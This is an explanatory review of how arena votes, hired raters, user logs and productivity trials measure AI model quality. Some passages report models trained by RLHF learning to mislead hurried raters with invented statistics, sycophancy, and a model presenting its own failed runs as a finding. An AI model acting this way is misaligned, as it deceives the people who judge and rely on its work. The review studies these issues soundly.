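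However, some of BigCodeArena's voters were close to being expert raters. Zhuo and colleagues recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience, gave them detailed guidelines and required conversations of at least two turns. The researchers then dropped all shorter conversations, so the volunteers may have cast a good share of the remaining votes.

Chiang and colleagues think most disagreements between voters and experts arose because the prompt had no single right answer, and that voters also missed factual errors. Experts are better at judging factual errors, but they didn't write the prompts, so they may have been wrong about what the voters wanted.

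In all three studies, the experts judged answers to prompts that visitors had written, so the studies test whether visitors are competent judges but not whether their prompts resemble what people ask elsewhere. A different mix of prompts can change which system wins even if all the raters agree on every answer, as the earlier example of factual and personal prompts showed.

### Careless, dishonest and arbitrary votes

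Nobody pays visitors to vote carefully, and some probably click at random to see the models' names. Random votes pull every win rate toward 50%. Voters did favor GPT-4-Turbo less strongly than the experts did, choosing it in 76% and 81% of battles where experts chose it in 83% to 89%. The gap is roughly what we would see if a fifth to a quarter of voters clicked at random and the rest judged like experts. But voters overlooking errors would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from these figures how many votes were careless.

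Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 real votes and replaced 10% with random ones. Of the three models they tracked, one rose five places in the ranking, one fell five, and one didn't move. Moves in both directions suggest noise among closely matched models. With enough votes, careless voting spread evenly across models would shrink the gaps between them but not change their order.

Dishonest votes are more dangerous because they all push the same way. Zhao and colleagues showed that a developer could recognize its own model's answers at least 91% of the time from the probabilities the model gives to each word. In a simulation where 10% of votes used this method to favor a model, each of the three models tested rose at least four places. They also got 100 automated prompts and votes past the live site's bot checks, voting only for ties to avoid distorting the data.

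Careful voters can disagree too. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students unlimited time and clear guidelines to evaluate answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement on qualities like reasoning and writing style ranged from slightly below chance to a kappa of 0.27. A site that tried to remove careless voters by looking for disagreement would therefore also remove careful ones on open questions.

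### The pull of length and formatting

Visitors to these sites tend to prefer longer answers. This is a problem for a ranking of ability, since a developer can make a model wordier without making it any more capable. The usual remedy, called style control, adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}}$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $\gamma$ is how strongly voters reward length. Researchers estimate $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together from the votes. They can separate the effect of strength from that of length because the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. They add separate terms for headings, lists and bold type.

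In VisionArena, the length of an answer affected votes far more than any formatting feature did. The coefficient for length, $\gamma$, was 0.27 overall, 0.19 for homework problems and 0.46 for requests to describe an image. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on the researchers' scale would win 57% of battles overall and 61% of those over image descriptions. Chou and colleagues concluded that InternVL2, the highest-ranked open model, owed its rank largely to style.

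Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar pattern on a rival site. An answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than its competitor won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

However, style control removes credit for length whether the extra text is padding or covers something the shorter answer left out. A style-controlled ranking estimates which model would win if the answers had the same length and formatting. This is useful for comparing ability but less useful for predicting what users will like, because they will get the answers at their actual length. Style control also corrects only for features that researchers can count, so a model that wins by flattering people keeps that advantage.

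### Developers who test many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million battles and found that some large companies had tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

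Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model inflates the model's score even if the versions are identical, because the top score is partly luck. If scores have a standard error of $\sigma$, the best of 10 identical versions will on average score about 1.5$\sigma$ too high, and the best of 27 about 2$\sigma$ too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so $\sigma$ was about 11. Choosing the best of 27 would add around 21 points, enough to raise a model's chance of beating an equal from 50% to 53%.

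LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated gains of 50 to 100 points from testing 10 to 20 versions. LMArena said these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also said that the two copies' scores differed by no more than expected from noise, that any developer could test privately, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

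LMArena is right that new votes will bring down a score that was too high by chance, but they won't remove a real advantage gained by choosing the version that best suits the site's visitors. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena regards helping developers find their best model as a benefit, and it is one if visitors want what users want. If they don't, each round of testing moves the model further toward the visitors' tastes.

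Llama 4 is the best-known case. When Meta announced the models in April 2025, it advertised the Arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public. The released version ranked far lower when the site tested it. Singh and colleagues point out that a listed model was not guaranteed to match the public one. LMArena says it has always meant to publish results only for publicly available models. We can't tell from the votes whether ordinary users would also have preferred the tuned version.

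Large companies also get more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. They also trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of this data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the site's prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, not human voters. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact figure, but we would still expect a model that has adapted to the site to improve on Arena-style prompts without improving much on other tasks.

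### Voters who become harder to please

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse, and sometimes the company has changed it. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether people's standards also rise. They used 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that period.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share held steady at about two thirds in 2024.

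The models on the site had meanwhile improved enough that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet across all battles, visitors called both answers bad 19.4% of the time at the start and 20.6% at the end.

A change in who visits the site can't fully explain this, because the same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. (Chen and colleagues identified voters by internet address, which several people may share.) Newcomers were also harsher in their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers had been, presumably because they had used better AI elsewhere.

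The most plausible alternative explanation is that prompts got harder. Adjusting for language, topic, difficulty and length reduced the monthly rise only slightly, to 1.57 points. But the data included labels for the prompts but not their text, so the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the rise came from people asking for more within each category.

As with ratings of pictures and sound, comparisons are more stable than absolute verdicts. If a developer compares raters' verdicts from one year with users' thumbs-downs from the next, the two may differ even if both groups have the same tastes. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the test as a reference. When they corrected each model's trend using the trend in other models' battles, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

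### Whether a visitor testing models is a real user

Visitors resemble users more than hired raters do, because they choose the prompt, know what they meant by it, and follow no guidelines. But many come to try out models, not because they need an answer. Chiang and colleagues expected mostly hobbyists and researchers, and Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls the site's community "model enthusiasts". The average conversation in the early data had 1.3 turns. Someone who types a riddle to see which model gets it wrong has a clear standard for judging answers they don't need.

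Chatbot Arena also lets people chat with a single model of their choice without voting. Chou and colleagues found that these direct chats had more coding, homework and diagram questions, while battles had more requests for jokes, stories and descriptions of images. They suspect that people use direct chat to get free help with daily tasks from expensive models. If so, battles overrepresent the kinds of prompts where response length sways voters most.

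Two newer projects try to get closer to ordinary users. The first, HUMAINE, focuses on who votes. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work for Prolific, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through the company. They sampled people by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match census figures. Participants chose a topic, talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, then picked a winner overall and on four qualities.

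Participants' preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for political affiliation. A Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34, fifth among Americans over 55, and tenth among Britons over 55. A site with mostly young visitors could therefore rank a model higher than the general public would, and Chatbot Arena doesn't ask visitors their age.

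HUMAINE's participants were sampled more carefully than Arena's visitors, but being paid £9 an hour to have a conversation made them less like real users. They also had trouble judging trust, ethics and safety, where they called 65% of comparisons a tie, compared with 10% when judging which model was better overall. Many short conversations probably gave them no reason to distrust either model.

The second project, Scale AI's Showdown, addresses the timing of votes by collecting them while people are already using a model. Its users chat with a model of their choice in an app, which occasionally offers a second answer from another model. They can decline before seeing either answer. If they accept, they pick one without knowing which model wrote which, and the conversation continues from the chosen answer.

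The people who vote on Showdown are closer to real users, but they aren't a cross-section of the public. Their median age is 31, and 89% have a college degree. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that they vote voluntarily and without pay, and get free access to expensive models. They belong to the contributor network that Scale AI uses for data labeling, so many may be paid raters voting in their spare time.

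Both projects put Gemini 2.5 Pro first before any correction for style, which is some evidence that first place doesn't depend on one group of people. But the mix of prompts can affect a ranking. On Showdown, Scale AI compared versions of Anthropic's Claude that reason at length before they answer with versions that don't. The reasoning versions did better on hard prompts but had no clear advantage overall, because most prompts were easy or moderate. A site that attracted people with harder questions could rank the same models the other way round.

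In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 100,000 Showdown battles and found that people's jobs also affected which models they preferred and what they asked. Software engineers and non-experts preferred different families of models on coding tasks, according to Scale Labs, the company's research arm. A coding ranking that pooled their votes would therefore recommend the wrong model to at least one group.

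## Experiments with a measurable result: does the preferred answer help?

Some tasks have a right answer or an outcome that researchers can measure, such as whether a program passes its tests or how long the work took. On these tasks, researchers can check raters' and users' judgments against the facts as well as against each other. They can't do this when a rater and a user disagree about a reply to someone who has just lost a job, because nobody can look up who was right.

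### Confident answers with hidden errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes from raters. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts included an instruction, hidden from the raters, to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Workers on Prolific then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

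| Style of answer | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers did | Raters' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

A developer who relied on the raters would conclude that the assertive answers were the most accurate of the three kinds, but by the researchers' count they were the least accurate. That reversal is uncertain because the 300 answers covered five styles, with at most about 60 answers in each. A difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could arise by chance in samples that small, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance.

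The guidelines told raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay gave them little reason to. Raters got £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes per pair to read both answers and check them for seven kinds of error.

In an earlier round, the raters agreed with one another fairly well about factual errors (0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could also have agreed because they all skipped the same check.

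In that round, a separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. When raters looked for errors first, their overall scores followed the errors more closely, though part of this may come from raters keeping their scores consistent with the errors they had found. Having raters check facts before they choose might improve preference labels, but Hosking and colleagues paid twice as much for error checking as for a simple score.

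### Raters with too little time

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. But *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for the part with people, the researchers had told the model to deceive them. The result therefore shows that a model can fool people when told to, but not that ordinary training would teach it to.

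Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training does this. They used RLHF to train small models on two tasks, then had people judge answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. In the first task, the model read a story, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters from Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They could run the programs and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

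| Task and source of the training reward | Raters' wrong decisions, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model based on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

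The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the second row, raters did worse than chance.

The raters weren't being lazy, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so raters had to rely on the model's argument. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. One rater approved a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

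The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests but every test the student wrote. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the official tests, but the student could easily find its mistake.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary training caused this. They found that the training code cut each story to about a tenth of the average story length before giving it to the model. GPT-4o judged that in about 87% of cases the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward model was given none of the story. When neither model has the information needed to find the right answer,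 the model being trained can raise its score only by making its answers sound right.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave the full story to both models. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before it answered. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, so most of the improvement came from the full stories.

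Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters don't have time to read long documents either. That is a fair reason to withhold the story from the reward model, but not from the model that has to answer the question, since no developer would want to train a model on questions it can't answer.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the part with human raters. The problems they found affected how the models learned, not how people judged the results, so the original experiment is still good evidence that hurried raters accept well-argued mistakes. It is now weak evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to exploit those raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that this can happen in principle and say it has happened in real products trained on users' reactions. The best-known case is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o.

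The corrected experiment is also mildly encouraging about human preferences. The reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena's visitors, who were not judging these stories and may often have missed factual errors. Even so, once the reward model was given the evidence, optimizing for its scores made the answers much more accurate.

### Programmers against the clock

Users have one big advantage over raters because they have to do something with the answer. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes users' preferences a good guide to what helps them. They gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. Thirty-nine worked without AI. Each of the others got one of seven models, either in a chat window or as autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types.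 The models had no information about the task unless the programmer supplied it, much as in real life, where users have to explain what they have in mind.

People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table compares three models that the researchers tested in both forms:

| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time per task | 10 seconds slower | 64 seconds faster | 78 seconds faster |
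| Autocomplete suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat replies from which people copied code | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness rating, out of 10 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

Programmers rated CodeLlama-34b the least helpful model and used its suggestions least, even though it seems to have saved them about a minute per task and the smaller CodeLlama saved them no time. The low ratings may reflect two faults that annoyed programmers but apparently didn't slow them down much. More than half of those who commented on its autocomplete said that it ignored the context, for example by suggesting code in the wrong programming language. In chat, it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two models.

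Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance, but the evidence is thin. GPT-3.5 ranked first of the three models on both preference and task time, so the mismatch comes entirely from the order of the two CodeLlama models. Those two showed no statistically significant difference in suggestions accepted or replies copied, and CodeLlama-34b's advantage over working without AI was not significant either. A safer conclusion is that programmers can undervalue a useful model when it irritates them.

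Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly laid out, then delete it, so whether they kept the code was a more revealing signal than whether they accepted it. Code from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 was still there after a minute more often than code from CodeLlama-7b. This pattern fits the time savings better than the acceptance rates do.

Mozannar and colleagues also compared the results with HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems for testing models without users. Models that did better on it generally saved people more time, but not in proportion. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than the chat version of CodeLlama-7b, and its users were 23% faster. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8% faster, and the margin of error included zero. GPT-4o, the strongest model, saved no more time than GPT-3.5,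 though people rated it the most helpful, at 6.9.

The effect also depended on the kind of task. AI cut about 26% off the time people spent on tasks that involved rearranging data, but added about 11% to the time they spent on algorithm puzzles, which the researchers had taken from HumanEval. So a model that does well on a benchmark by itself doesn't necessarily make people faster, even on the same kind of problem.

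No model significantly increased the number of tasks people finished, perhaps because 35 minutes was too short. The participants were also mostly students working on small exercises, where a misleading suggestion wastes a few minutes at most.

### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of experts doing their own work. The researchers ran it at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, such as bug fixes, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models of early 2025.

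Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before they started, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its true size is uncertain. It is much clearer that the developers misjudged the effect, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they estimated. They had every reason to know how long their work takes, and months of practice with the tools didn't correct their impression.

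A plausible explanation is that AI saved the developers effort, which they mistook for saved time. Suppose (with invented figures) that fixing a bug takes a developer 60 minutes of concentration without AI. With AI it takes 71 minutes, but only 46 of them are hard thinking, and the other 25 are spent waiting for the model and skimming its output. The developer may remember the job as shorter. A thumbs-up, a satisfaction survey or a return visit the next day would then record a success.

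The developers may have been right to like the tools, since someone can reasonably prefer 71 easy minutes to 60 hard ones. They were wrong only about the time, which matters a lot to an employer who buys the tools to get more work done.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

The slowdown is a result about early-2025 tools, which were far weaker than today's. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time tasks seemed to go faster with AI:

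| | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR (2026) warns that the new figures are unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

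This can hide a large benefit. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average of 30%. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

Several other problems probably made AI look less useful than it was. Developers sometimes gave up on tasks when they couldn't use AI, and if those were the longest ones, the average time without AI would look too short. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

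METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates are likely a lower bound. Treating them as a lower bound assumes that developers know which of their tasks AI speeds up. The first trial raises some doubt about this, because developers badly misjudged the average effect. But developers can misjudge the average and still be right that some tasks benefit more than others, and a developer is unlikely to have imagined a difference between two hours and 20.

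The refusals are more interesting evidence about users than the times are. Turning down paid work rather than giving up a tool is a much stronger sign of wanting it than a thumbs-up. The refusals alone don't show that AI made these developers faster, because people would also refuse if the tool just made the work more pleasant. One developer compared going without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, a comparison that is as much about comfort as speed.

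The refusals also make the question harder to study. The more people want a tool, the fewer will agree to be in the group that goes without it, and those who do will tend to value it least. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or going back to fixed tasks that the researchers choose. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding work back, but developers would no longer be working on their own problems, which is one of the differences between using a system and rating it.

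### Work graded by the people who need it

The research group Epoch AI has tested models by giving them its own staff's work and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of the requirements for human work that the model's output meets. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

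Epoch's staff are both expert raters and prospective users. They know what the work is for, and they have to fix it if it is bad. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A rater who read only the write-up could easily have been impressed.

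GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, but that doesn't mean they would save 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it, and someone still has to find the faults. The requirements the models met may also have been the easy ones.

The two models also scored almost the same on Epoch's benchmark index, at 166 and 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, Epoch again tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the staff's standard, not even the two that lead the index.

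The two models tied at 65% in October, but a test with only 11 tasks is too small to show that they were equally good at this work. Suppose the difference between their scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure). The average difference over 11 tasks would then have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so one model could be as much as 15 points better than the other. The scores also reflect the standards of one research group's staff, who, for example, marked down a chart for clutter that other employers might not mind.

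Still, the index does not show customers that even its top models fall short of one employer's standard. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended tasks that need judgment, which are also the slowest for humans to grade.

### When raters and users go wrong

Raters and users both make mistakes, but their mistakes are fairly predictable. Raters are most likely to be wrong when checking an answer takes longer than the job allows. A developer can predict this by timing one careful check. If it takes 20 minutes to verify an answer about tax and the job allows four, the rater will mostly be judging how convincing the answer sounds. Giving raters more time, a source document or an answer key would help a lot here, and much more than hiring better raters.

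Users are most likely to be wrong about whether AI helped when they can't see what would have happened otherwise. A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and has to guess how long the other way would have taken. If AI made the work feel easier, the developer will probably guess in its favor. The crossword solvers had a similar problem. They gave their highest ratings to a model that didn't reliably improve their answers, but they couldn't compare their puzzle with one they had solved alone. Users' verdicts are more trustworthy when the result is quick and obvious, as when a program crashes.

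Raters and users can also make the same error. Both may prefer a fluent, confident answer, since raters may lack the time to check it and users may see no reason to doubt it. Their agreement is some evidence that people like the answer, but only weak evidence that it is true or saves them time.

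## Observation of users' reactions in deployed systems

A company that runs a chatbot can log what users typed, what the chatbot answered and what the users did next. These users had their own questions and reasons for asking, and nobody gave them guidelines, so logs avoid most of the differences between rating a chatbot's answers and using them. But a log only records how someone reacted to the answer they got, not how they would have reacted to a different one.

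It is hard to tell from logs why reactions differ. Suppose a company offers a fast model and a slower, stronger one, and users save the stronger one for hard questions. The stronger model may then get more thumbs-downs because its questions were harder. An analyst can compare questions of similar difficulty, but only to the extent that difficulty can be judged from the logs. Logs are much better evidence of how often people react and what they complain about.

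### The few who click

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used a coding assistant in the company's internal code editor. Over nine weeks, the developers sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations, but clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200 (0.6%) of the assistant's replies.

A popular chatbot would still collect plenty of clicks at that rate. The bigger problem is that people who click differ from people who don't. If $s$ is the share of users who are satisfied, $u$ is the chance that a satisfied user clicks thumbs-up, and $d$ is the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs-down, then

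$$\text{positive share of clicks} = \frac{s\,u}{s\,u+(1-s)\,d}$$

In this invented example, 10,000 people use a chatbot and 90% of them are satisfied. Of the satisfied users, 1% click thumbs-up, and 3% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down. The company then gives the chatbot a warmer tone, which makes satisfied users twice as likely to click.

| Version | Satisfied users | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive share of clicks |
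|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,000 | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Warmer, equally satisfying | 9,000 | 180 | 30 | 86% |
| Warmer, less satisfying | 8,180 | 164 | 55 | 75% |

The positive share rises from 75% to 86% even though no more people are satisfied. In the bottom row, satisfaction has fallen by eight percentage points, but the clicks don't show it. The company can't work out $s$ from the clicks alone, because it doesn't know $u$ or $d$.

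### Copying, regenerating and leaving

Behavior provides evidence even about people who never rate an answer. But the same action can have opposite meanings. Someone may copy a piece of code because it is good or because they want to find out whether it works. They may press the button for a new answer because the first one was bad or because they want more ideas, such as names for a cat. A person who leaves after one reply may have found what they needed or given up.

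Developers of coding tools have long counted how often programmers accept a suggestion. Nam and colleagues point out that this works for autocomplete but not for chat, where users don't necessarily accept anything. A company can count return visits for any tool, but the results come late.

Conversation length is especially easy to misread. In the Google data, conversations lasted about ten turns when developers sounded unhappy, about six when they sounded happy, and about four when they sounded neutral. A company that treated length as a sign of interest would count frustrated users among its most engaged.

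*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used conversations with BlenderBot, an early chatbot from Meta, to test several signals as guides to a good reply. Optimizing for longer conversations could produce more controversial or unfriendly replies, perhaps because arguments also keep people typing, whereas optimizing for positive reactions could make such replies rarer.

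### What users write next

Users often judge the last answer in their next message, and they may also explain what was wrong with it. Nam and colleagues used an AI model to label the sentiment of every message after the first in each conversation, on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The model at first mistook pasted error messages for anger, so they added a step to pick out the words the developer had written.

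The program labeled about 7% of all messages as negative and 1% as positive, yielding 13 times as many reactions as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The two signals tended to agree, but only 32 messages had both. In a separate sample, the program's labels matched those of two researchers 75% of the time.

The match was also 75% for neutral messages, and the program labeled about three quarters of all messages neutral. If a quarter of those really contained praise or a complaint, the program missed reactions in about 19% of all messages and found them in only 8%.

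Developers who sounded happier in the first four weeks were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who came back. Return visits were a similarly weak sign of trouble when people's videos failed to play. Nam and colleagues also warn that sentiment reflects what users think of an answer, not whether it is correct. A developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or thank the assistant for one with a subtle mistake.

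OpenAI has applied the same idea to ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) separates messages that ask for information or advice from those that ask ChatGPT to produce something. In a passage quoted by National Review, the paper reports that the "asking" messages did better on both an automated measure of satisfaction and users' direct feedback. It is encouraging that the two signals agree, but the automated measure is hard to validate against the human labels used to check it. According to Thoughtful Technologist's critique of the paper, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, the people who labeled the conversations barely agreed with one another about the quality of the interaction (kappa = 0.13).

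### From complaints to preference pairs

Developers can try to train models on what users say they dislike. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for turning complaints into the kind of data that raters normally supply. It uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing their logs.

One study used GPT-4 to check 148,715 conversations for nine signs of user satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision or a complaint that the answer ignored the question. Another team had derived these signs from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. GPT-4 found satisfaction in 5,447 conversations and dissatisfaction in 13,582, together about 12.8% of the total. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts,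 with a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.

The researchers then turned each complaint into a preference pair. The prompt was the conversation up to the answer that annoyed the user, and that answer was the rejected response. GPT-4 summarized what the user seemed to want, such as short and direct answers, and wrote the preferred response to fit that summary. The researchers also told GPT-4 to keep its responses safe, because some users wanted explicit content. They made 20,281 pairs.

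So only half of each pair comes from a user's reaction. The user disliked the rejected response but never saw the new, preferred one. When GPT-4 judged a sample of 500 pairs using the user's wishes as a checklist, it chose the new response more than 70% of the time. Without the checklist, it often favored answers that didn't meet those wishes.

Shi and colleagues trained three small models on these pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on pairs made with prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. GPT-4 wrote two new responses to each prompt and picked the better one. The table shows how often the models beat a fixed opponent on AlpacaEval, a test of 805 questions with an AI judge. The win rates are corrected for response length.

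| Model | Before training | After WildFeedback | After UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 3 | 22.9% | 34.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 39.4% | 40.6% |

Most of the improvement also appears with UltraFeedback, so it probably comes from imitating GPT-4. Users' complaints can account for only the remaining difference, which is about two points for two of the models and slightly negative for Qwen 2. (Qwen 2 did better with WildFeedback in another version of the experiment, where it wrote both responses itself.) Even that difference may come from the prompts, since WildFeedback's came from real users and UltraFeedback's from instruction datasets.

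On a test made from other users' complaints, LLaMA 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when GPT-4, which was again the judge, had a checklist of what the user wanted. This is more relevant evidence that the training helped with the things users complain about, but it still relies on GPT-4's judgments, and no users tried the trained models.

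A model trained on WildFeedback also learns mostly from users who complain. Users in these conversations gave written feedback about twice as often when they were dissatisfied as when they were satisfied, and most gave none.

### A noisy signal

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were less optimistic about training on such reactions. They labeled 109 conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena by hand and found feedback in more than half of the messages users sent later in a conversation. This is far more than GPT-4 found for WildFeedback, partly because they counted any request that implied the last answer fell short, such as asking for labels on a chart. A smaller OpenAI model found only 36% of the feedback they had labeled. Estimates of how often users react therefore depend heavily on the definition of feedback and the model used to detect it.

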